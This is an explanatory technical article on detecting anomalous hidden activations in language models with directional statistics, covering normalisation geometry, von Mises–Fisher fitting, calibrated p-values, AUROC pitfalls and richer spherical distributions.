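# Detecting anomalous hidden activations in language models with directional statistics

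## Hidden activations, normalisation and anomalies

Directional statistics is the branch of statistics for data that are directions, such as wind bearings, which can be represented as points on a sphere. Researchers have recently applied it to the internal states of language models. A language model turns each piece of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector over many steps. At many of these steps, most models also rescale the vector to a fixed length, which makes it a point on a sphere. This motivates using directional statistics to detect anomalies. The analyst records the directions of the vectors on ordinary text, fits a distribution to them (usually the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere), and flags a new vector if its direction is improbable under that distribution.

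When such an alarm works, the reason is still unclear. The activations may really follow a spherical distribution. But the alarm may instead work because its builders had labelled examples, or because a single direction happened to separate the good cases from the bad, in which case the spherical model is unnecessary. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be careful about which vectors lie on a sphere and what "anomalous" means.

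### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of d numbers for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP block, a small neural network that works on each token separately. A hidden activation, or hidden state, is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and a d of 768, so a ten-token prompt yields 120 hidden activations, counting one per token after each layer.

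*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual picture of this computation. A block reads from a token's vector through a linear projection, which takes weighted sums of the vector's entries, and writes by adding its result back to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks so far have added. A later block can remove earlier material only by adding its negative.

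Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …*, a description of language models in the terms of control theory, writes out the two steps of a layer. With h for the stream and LN for a normalisation, they are:

h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

The attention block also takes the normalised vectors of earlier tokens as input. Twelve layers make 24 such additions. In both lines, the block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, and its output is added to the unnormalised stream. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

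Building a detector also requires choosing which activations to use. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, uses the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) averaged activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, at each of the 46 layers of Google's Gemma-2-27B. A mean over hundreds of tokens is a different statistical quantity from the activation at a single token, even where both papers use the term "the activation" of a text.

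### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalisations are in common use. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s + β

Here RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared entry of x, m is the mean of the entries, and s is their standard deviation. The gain γ holds one learned multiplier per entry, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and β is a learned shift. Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid division by zero.

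This example leaves out γ, β and ε. If x = (9, 3, 3, 1), the squares of its entries are 81, 9, 9 and 1, which add up to 100, so their average is 25 and RMS(x) = 5. RMSNorm returns (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). The squares of these entries add up to 4, so the result has length √4 = 2.

For LayerNorm, the mean is 4. Subtracting it gives (5, −1, −1, −3), whose squares sum to 36 and average 9, so s = 3. Dividing by s gives (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1), which also has length 2 and whose entries sum to zero.

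Both lengths in the example follow from the definitions of the normalisations. RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so dividing x by it gives a vector of length √d in the same direction. Every nonzero input therefore lands on the sphere of radius √d. LayerNorm adds a restriction. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) breaks it into three steps: remove the part of x that lies along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), scale the remainder to length 1, and multiply by √d. The first step makes the output entries sum to zero, so the outputs lie on a flat slice through the sphere, which is itself a sphere of one dimension less. With four numbers, it is an ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space.

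The lost dimension hardly matters in practice. Gupta and colleagues ran a million Wikipedia tokens through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden activations and the vector (1, 1, …, 1) before normalisation. The average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees in six of the models, so their activations had almost no component along that vector to remove. In GPT-2 XL, the average was 101.5 degrees.

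The gain matters more, because it can give two points on the same sphere very different lengths. Suppose γ = (1, 1, 1, 3). The normalised vector (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), with length 2.08. The reversed input (1, 3, 3, 9) normalises to (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.8), also of length 2, but the gain makes it (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 5.4), with length 5.47. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*: if no entry of γ is zero, RMSNorm's outputs fill an ellipsoid whose semi-axes have lengths √d·|γᵢ|, here 2, 2, 2 and 6. The ellipsoid is a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. They usually all equal 1 at the start of training, but their absolute values generally differ soon after. LayerNorm's ellipsoid can also be tilted, and β moves its centre away from the origin. Riechers (2024) adds in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*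 that ε places the outputs very slightly inside the surface.

Trained gains are far from uniform. Hollowell found multipliers of up to about 82 in the final RMSNorm of Gemma-2-27B. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on whole vectors in Llama-3-8B, where d = 4,096 and RMSNorm without a gain would give every vector a length of exactly 64. The vectors entering the attention blocks had an average length of 29.5 and a maximum of 46.2, and were rotated by an average of 19.6 degrees relative to the stream. Rescaling the whole vector cannot rotate it and RMSNorm has no shift, so the gain must cause all of the rotation.

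The ellipsoid is partly a result of how the model's weights are written. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that where a linear map directly follows the normalisation, the map can absorb the gain, because multiplying the columns of its weight matrix by γ gives a model with identical outputs and no gain. An analyst may therefore use the vector just before the gain, which lies on an exact sphere, without misdescribing the model. However, the angles between vectors differ between the two versions, so the scores of any detector that relies on angles will differ too. Gemma 3 also normalises the outputs of its blocks before adding them to the stream. No linear map directly follows that normalisation, so the gain does set the size of what the block adds.

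The surface can be measured precisely. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, took next-token probabilities from four open-weight models, undid the last linear map and the gain, and measured how far the results lay from the unit sphere. The model that had produced the probabilities always gave the smallest distance, by several orders of magnitude, and the test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint. This precision does not help with anomaly detection, because every input to a model lands on the same surface, whether it is harmful or harmless, familiar or strange. A detector has to use *where* on the sphere a vector falls, and the architecture does not fix the distribution of those positions.

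### Which vectors lie on a sphere

The original transformer of 2017 normalised after each addition, a design known as post-norm. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) writes it as h_next = LN(h + F(h)), where F is a block. The stream therefore lies on a sphere or ellipsoid after every block. Most later models are pre-norm, which use h_next = h + F(LN(h)), as in the two steps of a layer described above. *KiteNorm* (2026) is among the papers that have renewed interest in post-norm, and a few designs, such as nGPT, keep the whole stream at unit length. Most detector papers, however, study pre-norm models, in which no normalisation ever acts directly on the stream, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes.

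Nothing then fixes the stream's length, and it tends to grow. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. Their favoured explanation, which they call a guess, is that a block cannot easily cancel earlier material because normalising its input removes the information about how large that material is, but it can outweigh the material by writing something larger. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports factors of 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for a Llama model over the five layers it samples. These papers cover different ranges of layers, so their factors are not directly comparable.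 Heimersheim and Turner also saw the length fall in parts of some models from the research group EleutherAI. The Peri-LN design, which normalises both the input and the output of each block, gives more regular lengths according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), but it still does not fix the stream's length.

An analyst can also put a vector from anywhere in a model on the unit sphere by dividing it by its length. This works for any nonzero vector, whether or not it comes from a model. When a paper reports that activations lie on a sphere, the sphere may therefore come from the model or from the analyst's own rescaling. The table shows the example vector in each case, with RMSNorm as the normalisation.

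| Vector | Entries | Length | Where such vectors can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, pre-norm model | (9, 3, 3, 1) | 10 | anywhere |
| What a block reads, before the gain | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) | 2 | sphere of radius √4 |
| What a block reads, after the gain (1, 1, 1, 3) | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 2.08 | ellipsoid with semi-axes 2, 2, 2, 6 |
| Stream after the analyst's division | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | 1 | unit sphere |

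The last row is the second row divided by 2. The best argument for the analyst's division is that it discards only the vector's length, which RMSNorm also discards before the next block reads the stream. The vectors (9, 3, 3, 1) and (90, 30, 30, 10) become the same point under the division, and RMSNorm also gives the next block the same input for both. Some evidence also suggests that meaning depends mostly on direction. Hollowell found that, in the last layers of Gemma-2-27B, the vectors for different emotions typically kept their nearest neighbours even where their lengths had fallen.

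But the length still has effects later on. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10, the stream turns by 5.7 degrees; at length 100 it turns by 0.6 degrees. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the consequence for pre-norm models, in which the deeper blocks contribute less and less to the total. Length is also where some of the oddest activations stand out. In Llama-3-8B Gupta and colleagues found a mean stream length of 12 and a maximum of 549, and division by length maps both to 1. (The massive activations that build up in such streams, single entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, leave their mark on the direction as well.)

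The length of a hidden activation may also reflect what the model is doing. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without explicit step-by-step reasoning and found longer hidden activations in the reasoning mode. In the last quarter of the layers of four models, length had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Length had higher correlations, 0.84 to 0.88, with the strength of "reasoning features", but these are weaker evidence because they run across all layers and both quantities rise towards the end of the network. The entropy result is more relevant here because high entropy is a plausible warning sign of a made-up answer, and a detector that uses only direction misses any part of that signal found only in the length.

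### What counts as an anomaly

An activation is anomalous only relative to a reference set of activations that the analyst has chosen to treat as normal. Researchers use "anomalous" for quite different things. The input may be unfamiliar, such as a Finnish recipe given to a detector fitted on English news. The answer may be a hallucination, which is fluent text that is false. The prompt may be harmful, such as a request for help in making a poison. Or the model may reach its answer in an unusual way, such as by repeating a number the user suggested instead of working out the sum as it normally does. In that last case, the answer itself can look entirely ordinary.

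A statistical test on activations measures how rare they are, not whether the input is harmful. The Finnish recipe is rare but harmless, while the request for a poison may be phrased as a cooking question in plain English and fall in the middle of the reference set. Hallucinations need not be rare either. If 30 of 100 reference answers are false and nobody has removed them, the detector learns to treat false answers as normal.

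An analyst who collects the most extreme activations should expect many of them to fall on uninteresting tokens. Heimersheim and Turner excluded the beginning-of-text token from their averages because its residual stream grows differently from any other token's. By their measure, every prompt contains a highly unusual activation. Hollowell searched 25.1 million tokens of ordinary text for the point where each of 171 emotion vectors responded most strongly. For 52.6% of the vectors, the peak fell on a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. For random directions, the figure was 66% across their top windows.

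### Detectors and their scores

A one-class detector models a reference set containing only normal examples and flags anything that fits the model poorly. A two-class detector learns to separate labelled normal and anomalous examples. Both can use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, with the one-class detector fitting a single distribution to the normal examples and the two-class detector fitting one to each class.

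Harmful prompts can be less anomalous than harmless ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector measures the angle between a prompt's activation and the mean direction of the reference set. Five new harmless prompts lie at 20, 22, 25, 28 and 40 degrees, and four harmful ones at 12, 14, 17 and 23 degrees. The harmful prompts tend to be closer to the centre, perhaps because their wording is similar. A one-class detector that flags everything beyond 35 degrees catches none of them and flags one harmless prompt, so its false positive rate, the share of normal cases that it flags, is 20%. A two-class detector with access to the labels can learn the opposite rule. If it flags everything below 18 degrees, it catches three of the four harmful prompts with no false positives.

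Both results depend on a threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. If a larger angle means a higher score, the harmful prompt scores higher in only two of them, where its angle is 23 degrees and the normal prompt's is 20 or 22, so the AUROC is 2/20 = 0.10. If a smaller angle means a higher score, the AUROC is 0.90. The activations and the geometry are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from knowing which end of the scale is abnormal, and that requires labelled examples.

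A detector described as one-class has still used labels if its designers looked at harmful examples to choose the sign of the score, the threshold or the best of 40 layers, so it is worth checking how they chose these settings. For an openly two-class detector, the natural comparison is a plain linear classifier trained on the same labels. If the plain classifier does as well, the spherical distribution has not improved detection.

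A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be impractical because most of its alarms are false. If ten of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a detector that catches all ten at a false positive rate of 1% has an AUROC of at least 0.99. But it also raises about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms is correct. When anomalies are rare, the share of them caught at a fixed, very low false positive rate is a more useful measure, and the AUROC alone does not determine it.

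## The von Mises–Fisher model and testing one new vector

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the model behind most of these detectors in *Dispersion on a Sphere* (1953) to study the magnetisation of rocks. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetised along the Earth's magnetic field at the time. Each specimen therefore gives one direction in space, and specimens from the same period give directions scattered around a common centre. J. Hospers, a geophysics student, had collected specimens in Iceland that fell into two groups, one magnetised along the present field and the other against it, which suggested that the field had once reversed. To test this, Fisher needed to estimate a group's centre and how widely its directions scattered.

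Ordinary averages can fail for directions. Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, gives the simple example that the bearings 1° and 359° average to 180°, which points the wrong way. Gauss's theory of errors could ignore this problem because astronomers' and surveyors' errors were small enough to cover only a tiny, nearly flat patch of the sphere. The magnetic directions in some of Fisher's rocks were much more scattered. Mardia refitted both of Fisher's samples. The nine specimens from the lava of 1947–48 have a concentration κ of 39.53, and under the fitted model half of such directions lie within 11° of the centre, so a flat approximation would have been adequate. The 45 older specimens have a κ of only 7.51, so half of such directions lie within 25° and the curvature matters. Their mean direction was 3.9° from the exact reverse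 of the present field, which agrees well with a reversal.

### The density and its two parameters

Fisher worked in three dimensions. In d dimensions, the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) density of a unit vector x is

f(x) = c_d(κ) · exp(κ μᵀx)

Here μ is the mean direction, a unit vector at the centre of the distribution, and κ ≥ 0 is the concentration. The product μᵀx multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Both have length 1, so it equals the cosine of the angle between them. The density peaks at μ and falls off equally on all sides, and at κ = 0 it is uniform. The constant in front makes the total probability 1:

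c_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) · I_(d/2−1)(κ))

I is a modified Bessel function, which software computes numerically. The constant depends on κ and d but not on x, so it cancels in many comparisons.

Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005) brought the model into machine learning in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, where they used it to group text documents. They point out that the vMF has the greatest entropy of all densities on the sphere with a given average vector, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond that average. This makes it a sensible default, but it is not evidence that hidden activations follow it.

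To fit the model by maximum likelihood, average the reference vectors. The direction of the average is the estimate of μ, and its length is the mean resultant length R̄. For the three vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), the average is (0.73, 0), so the estimated μ is (1, 0) and R̄ is 0.73. The estimate of κ is the value at which the model's expected cosine to μ equals R̄:

A_d(κ) = I_(d/2)(κ) / I_(d/2−1)(κ) = R̄

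This equation has no closed-form solution, and root-finding software can overflow in high dimensions. Banerjee and colleagues truncated a continued fraction for A_d and added a correction that they found empirically, which gave

κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²)

For d = 1,000 and a true κ of 800, the formula gives 800.13. Two older textbook approximations, designed for very small and very large R̄, give 776.80 and 1,120.92. Hornik and Grün (2013), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the concentration parameter of von Mises–Fisher distributions*, later proved a bound on the formula's error. In high dimensions, this bound is about R̄/2.

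### Where the points lie in 4,096 dimensions

For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B, and a hypothetical R̄ of 0.5, the formula gives κ ≈ 2,730.5. The exact solution is 2,730.40, so the error is about 0.1, well within Hornik and Grün's bound of 0.25.

A value of κ means little without d. In three dimensions, a κ of 2,730 would put half of all points within 1.3 degrees of μ. In 4,096 dimensions, the same κ puts nearly all of them about 60 degrees away. Two effects compete. The density rises towards μ, but the amount of sphere available shrinks, because the points at cosine t to μ form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²). The probability density of the cosine itself combines the two:

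p(t) ∝ exp(κt) · (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2)

With d = 4,096, the exponent of the second factor is 2,046.5, so even a small step towards μ greatly reduces the available area on the sphere. The product peaks near t = 0.5.

The distribution of the cosine also has a very narrow peak. The variance of the cosine is the derivative of A_d, which Banerjee and colleagues give as 1 − R̄² − (d − 1)R̄/κ. At the exact κ, the standard deviation is 0.0105, so about 95% of points have cosines between 0.479 and 0.521, or angles between 58.6 and 61.4 degrees. Two independent points are typically 75.5 degrees apart, further than either is from the centre, because the cosine between them averages R̄² = 0.25.

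The approximate κ is not accurate enough to use in the variance expression, which subtracts a number just below 0.75 from 0.75. An error of 0.1 in κ raises the standard deviation from 0.0105 to 0.0117. The approximation (1 − R̄²)/√(d(1 + R̄²)) avoids the subtraction and gives 0.0105.

### Low density versus atypicality

Suppose a new vector has a cosine of 0.60 to μ, an angle of 53 degrees. Its density is higher than that of a typical reference vector by a factor of exp(2,730.4 × 0.1), which is more than 10^118. Yet its cosine is over nine standard deviations above the average. The sphere has about 10^141 times less area near cosine 0.60 than near 0.50, which outweighs the higher density, so cosines near 0.60 are about 10^22 times rarer than cosines near 0.50.

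A low-density test flags vectors whose density falls below a threshold, so it does not flag this one. It would also miss μ, the point of highest density, although the model almost never produces a vector near it. A typicality test flags vectors whose cosine with μ is far from the expected value in either direction, so it flags both.

Testing both sides barely changes the lower threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, a low-density test on this distribution flags cosines below 0.476, while a two-sided test flags those below 0.473 or above 0.527. The low-density test additionally flags only the narrow band between 0.473 and 0.476, and it misses every vector that is too close to the centre.

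A vector can be too close to the centre simply because it is an average. Averaging cancels scatter, so the average of four independent vectors from the example typically has a cosine of 0.76 with μ. If an analyst fits the model to single-token activations and then tests averages over several tokens, every average will score as extremely "normal" on a low-density test, whatever the text contains. The harmful prompts in the earlier invented example also lay unusually close to the centre. A two-sided test could flag the closest of them without labels, provided harmless prompts rarely lie that close.

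Both tests use only the cosine to μ. They therefore give an ordinary score to a vector 60 degrees from μ, even if its component perpendicular to μ points in a direction that no reference vector shares. This is correct under the vMF model, where all perpendicular directions are equally likely. But if real activations favour a few of those directions, the model discards the evidence that would have shown the vector to be anomalous.

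### Reference vectors score too well on their own fit

In practice μ is unknown, so the analyst estimates it from the reference set. Scoring those same vectors against the estimate makes them look more normal than they are.

Suppose we have 200 reference vectors from the example distribution. Two different vectors have an average dot product of 0.25, while any vector's dot product with itself is 1. Each reference vector makes up 1/200 of the mean vector, so its dot product with the mean is about 0.25 + 0.75/200 = 0.25375. A fresh vector contributed nothing to the mean, so its dot product with it is about 0.25. The mean has a length of about 0.5037, and dividing by this length gives cosines of 0.5037 for the reference vectors and 0.4963 for fresh ones. The gap is 0.0074, or about 0.7 standard deviations, although all the vectors come from the same distribution.

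This gap is enough to produce a false discovery. If an analyst compares the 200 fitted vectors with fresh ones of the same kind, the low-density score separates them with an AUROC of about 0.69. A threshold that flags 1% of the fitted vectors flags about 5% of fresh normal ones. The gap in standard deviations is approximately √(d(1 + R̄²)) / (nR̄) for n reference vectors, so it is inversely proportional to n. It is 0.07 with 2,000 vectors and between six and seven with 20, at which point the detector separates fitted vectors from fresh ones almost perfectly.

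The estimated centre is about 7 degrees from the true μ at n = 200, because small errors add up across 4,095 directions. The fitted κ is also too high, at about 2,765 instead of 2,730, because the vectors agree with their own average partly by chance, which inflates the measured clustering.

### Calibration on held-out vectors

To fix this, the analyst splits the reference set, estimates μ from one part, and uses the other part, the calibration set, only to measure how normal vectors score. The new vector's score can then be compared fairly with the calibration scores, because none of these vectors was used to estimate μ.

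The calibration scores can also replace the theoretical distribution of the cosine. With m calibration vectors, the rank-based p-value for an unusually low cosine is

p = (1 + number of calibration cosines at or below the new one) / (m + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. If three of 199 calibration cosines are at or below the new one, p = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. The analyst doesn't need a formula for the density. If the new vector is normal, it and the 199 calibration vectors are 200 interchangeable draws, so its cosine is equally likely to take any place in the ranking and has at most a 2% chance of being among the four lowest. For a two-sided test, the analyst computes one p-value for low cosines and another for high cosines, then doubles the smaller.

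With m calibration vectors, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/(m + 1), so 199 vectors cannot achieve a false positive rate below 0.5%, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. The guarantee on the false positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 vectors and a nominal rate of 5%, the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

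Dependence between the vectors is a more serious problem. Scealy, Heslop and colleagues (2021) raise it for rocks in *Directions Old and New*. Fisher's method assumes independent directions, but geologists usually take several specimens from each site and then combine the sites. Tokens from one prompt are related in much the same way. A thousand activations from ten prompts contain far less information about a new prompt than a thousand from a thousand prompts. The simplest solution is to use one score per prompt and keep all of a prompt's tokens on the same side of the split.

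Rank-based calibration gives the intended false positive rate for any score and any distribution, provided that the vectors are exchangeable. So achieving that rate with a calibrated vMF detector is not evidence that the vMF model fits the data.

### What the vMF score reduces to

The score from a single vMF distribution has an exact simpler equivalent. Expanding the squared distance between two unit vectors gives

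‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖μ‖² − 2μᵀx = 2 − 2μᵀx

The logarithm of the vMF density is κμᵀx plus a constant, where μ is the mean direction. For κ > 0, ranking unit vectors by density, by cosine similarity to μ or by closeness to μ therefore gives the same order. Changing κ while keeping it positive changes the scores but not their order, so it cannot change the AUROC. A detector that flags low vMF density has the same AUROC as one that flags low cosine similarity to μ, which takes one line of code to compute.

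*movMF*, a paper about software for fitting vMF mixtures, notes that a vMF distribution results from taking a normal distribution with mean μ and equal variance 1/κ in every direction and keeping only the vectors of length 1. Researchers in document search had adopted cosine similarity because it worked, and Banerjee and colleagues later used the vMF distribution's connection with cosines to give it a theoretical justification.

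With labelled examples, an analyst can fit one vMF distribution to the normal class, with centre μ₀, and another to the abnormal class, with centre μ₁. The standard way to compare them is the likelihood ratio, the density of x under the abnormal model divided by its density under the normal one. If both have the same κ, the constants cancel and the logarithm of the ratio is

κμ₁ᵀx − κμ₀ᵀx = κ(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀx

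When the two classes have equal concentrations, the log-ratio is a projection of x onto the line from one centre to the other, which makes it a linear classifier. When the concentrations differ, the log-ratio becomes (κ₁μ₁ − κ₀μ₀)ᵀx plus a constant, which is still linear in x. If the classes share a centre and differ only in concentration, it reduces to the cosine between x and that centre, and the labels determine which end of the scale is abnormal.

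Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, also uses a linear function of x. It can fit any direction, while the vMF ratio derives its direction from two averages and two concentrations. The vMF ratio therefore has less freedom to fit noise and may do better with few labels. However, it cannot account for spread that differs strongly between directions, as logistic regression can.

Labels greatly improve detection even if the vMF model is exactly right. Suppose that normal and abnormal activations follow vMF distributions with d = 4,096 and κ = 2,730, and that their centres, μ₀ and μ₁, are 5 degrees apart. The one-class score, the cosine to μ₀, averages 0.500 for normal vectors and 0.498 for abnormal ones, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and its AUROC is about 0.55. The projection onto μ₁ − μ₀ has an AUROC of about 0.99 on the same vectors. If the analyst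 has to estimate both centres, this AUROC drops to about 0.85 with 200 labelled vectors per class and 0.97 with 2,000.

### Outliers inside the reference set

Statisticians had studied outliers on the sphere long before language models existed, but mostly with a different problem in mind. They had a single sample, suspected that one of its members did not belong, and had no clean reference set. A test for this is a discordancy test. Fisher, Lewis and Willcox (1981), in *Tests of Discordancy for Samples from Fisher's Distribution on the Sphere*, compared several such tests on artificial and palaeomagnetic data and adapted one of them to samples with more than one outlier. (This Fisher is N. I. Fisher, not the Ronald Fisher of 1953.)

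One common construction compares the scatter of the sample with and without the suspect. Let R_n be the length of the sum of all n unit vectors and R_(n−1) the length of the sum without the suspect. If the vectors agree closely, R_n is almost n, and n − R_n measures their scatter. In three dimensions, the statistic is

E = (n − 2)(1 + R_(n−1) − R_n) / (n − 1 − R_(n−1))

The bracket in the numerator is the scatter that the suspect adds, and the denominator is the scatter of the rest. Suppose ten directions have R_10 = 9.60, and removing the most distant one gives R_9 = 8.90. The scatter falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and E = 8 × 0.30/0.10 = 24. For tightly clustered data, E approximately follows an F distribution with 2 and 2(n − 2) degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.000015. Because the analyst picked the most extreme of ten vectors, it is prudent to multiply the p-value by ten, but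 at 0.00015 the suspect is still clearly discordant.

That calculation does not apply to the 4,096-dimensional example. It works only when the data are concentrated enough to occupy a nearly flat patch, which in d dimensions requires κ to be much larger than d. In the example, κ is about two-thirds of d, and the vectors lie 60 degrees from their centre.

The older literature does help with contaminated reference sets. Punzo, Bekker and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling and detecting mild and gross anomalies in circular data*, trace discordancy tests on the circle back to Collett's work in 1980 and describe a recurrent weakness called masking, in which several outliers together shift the centre or inflate the scatter so that none stands out. False answers left in a hallucination detector's reference set could hide one another in this way.

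Punzo and colleagues model the contamination explicitly by fitting three components to the data at once: a cluster of regular observations, a more widely scattered cluster around the same centre for "mild" anomalies, and a uniform distribution for "gross" ones. They then calculate the probability that each observation belongs to each component and label it with the most probable one, so the analyst does not have to choose a threshold. They tested the method on the circle, with wind and animal-movement data, and cite work by others that extends the mild-anomaly model to the sphere.

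Contamination that is "mild" on a circle would be much easier to distinguish in high dimensions. On a circle, a cluster with half the concentration overlaps heavily with the original. In the 4,096-dimensional example, halving κ moves the typical cosine from 0.50 to 0.30, a shift of more than ten standard deviations, so the two clusters hardly overlap. This model also has no component for anomalies that are too close to the centre, because the contaminating cluster always has a lower concentration than the regular one.

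### Checking whether the model fits

The vMF model implies three properties that an analyst can check. The cosines to μ should follow the narrow distribution above. The vectors' components perpendicular to μ should point equally often in every direction around it. The direction of this component should also be independent of the cosine, so that vectors far from μ do not favour particular sides.

In three dimensions, the usual check of the second claim compares the vMF with the Kent distribution, whose contours are ovals instead of circles. Quantargo's *Hypothesis test for von Mises-Fisher distribution over Kent distribution* documents an implementation in the programming language R. It tests whether the ovalness is zero, by default with 999 bootstrap samples, which are artificial datasets that show how much the test statistic varies by chance. Outliers can make a well-fitting model look wrong,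 and a wrong model can make ordinary points look like outliers, so it is natural to do both kinds of test together, as *Goodness-of-fit and outlier detection procedures for samples from Fisher's distribution* (1982) did. (The Rayleigh and Bingham tests, by contrast, test a set of directions for uniformity.)

Principal component analysis is a quick way to check for equal scatter in 4,096 dimensions. Its leading component is the direction along which the reference vectors vary most. For 200 vectors drawn from the example vMF distribution, random-matrix theory predicts that this component accounts for about 0.75% of the total variance. If it accounts for 10% in 200 real activations, their scatter is unequal, even if their cosines closely match the predicted curve.

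Palaeomagnetic data from rocks also rarely follow a strict Fisher distribution, according to Love's *Fisher Statistics*, an encyclopedia article for geophysicists. Love fits the distribution to directions from the island of Réunion and finds that it captures most of their pattern but not all of it. Love considers the model most useful as a benchmark against which to measure departures, which is a reasonable standard for activations too. A detector can work with a misspecified model if the analyst calibrates it on held-out data, but then its scores are not literal probabilities.

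### Richer models and their cost

Several distributions on the sphere do not assume that the data form one round cluster. At d = 4,096, their numbers of free parameters differ by up to a factor of about 2,000.

| Model | What it can represent | Free parameters | At d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vMF | one round cluster | d | 4,096 |
| Power spherical | one round cluster | d | 4,096 |
| Mixture of k vMFs | k round clusters | kd + k − 1 | 40,969 for k = 10 |
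| Kent | one oval cluster | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | 8,390,655 |
| Angular central Gaussian | unequal spread, with x and −x equally likely | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | 8,390,655 |
| Fisher–Bingham | a preferred direction plus any quadratic shape | (d² + 3d − 2)/2 | 8,394,751 |
| General angular Gaussian | the directions of any normal distribution | (d² + 3d − 2)/2 | 8,394,751 |

The power spherical distribution replaces exp(κμᵀx) with (1 + μᵀx)^κ, which removes the Bessel functions and makes simulation faster. Its κ is on a different scale, so an average cosine of 0.5 at d = 4,096 requires κ = 4,095 instead of 2,730. The cosines then have a standard deviation of 0.0096. Like the vMF density, its density rises with the cosine, so the two distributions rank new vectors identically when they use the same μ. Switching to it can save computation, but it can improve the AUROC only through a slightly different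 estimate of μ.

Samaraweera and Ellingson (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Likelihood Ratio Tests for the Power Spherical Distribution*, show that the standard chi-squared thresholds can fail when there are many dimensions and few data. They simulated 100,000 datasets per setting and tested each for the true μ and κ, with thresholds that should reject 5% of the time. At d = 100 and κ = 2, the tests rejected too often with samples of up to about 100 vectors. The thresholds were accurate at higher concentrations or with enough data. For the difficult cases, they recommend a parametric bootstrap, which simulates datasets from the fitted model and sets the threshold from them. A few hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions provide even less data per dimension than those cases.

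A mixture of vMFs suits a reference set with several natural groups, such as prompts about cooking, law and programming. Banerjee and colleagues fit it with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from a guess at the clusters and computes each vector's probability of belonging to each one. It then re-estimates every centre and concentration from the vectors weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. In high dimensions, the probabilities become extreme. If two clusters have equal weights and a κ of 2,730, a vector whose cosine is 0.51 to one centre and 0.50 to the other belongs to the nearer one with odds of about 700 billion to one. These odds are only justified if the clusters really are vMF distributions. A simpler version of the algorithm assigns each vector entirely to its most probable cluster. With equal weights and concentrations,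 this is k-means clustering with cosine similarity.

The Kent and Fisher–Bingham distributions add squared terms to the exponent, so the density can fall off faster in some directions than in others. Dividing vectors from a normal distribution with any mean and covariance by their lengths gives the general angular Gaussian, which has similar flexibility. If the mean is zero, the result is the angular central Gaussian, which assigns the same density to a vector and its opposite and therefore suits axes better than a one-sided cluster of activations.

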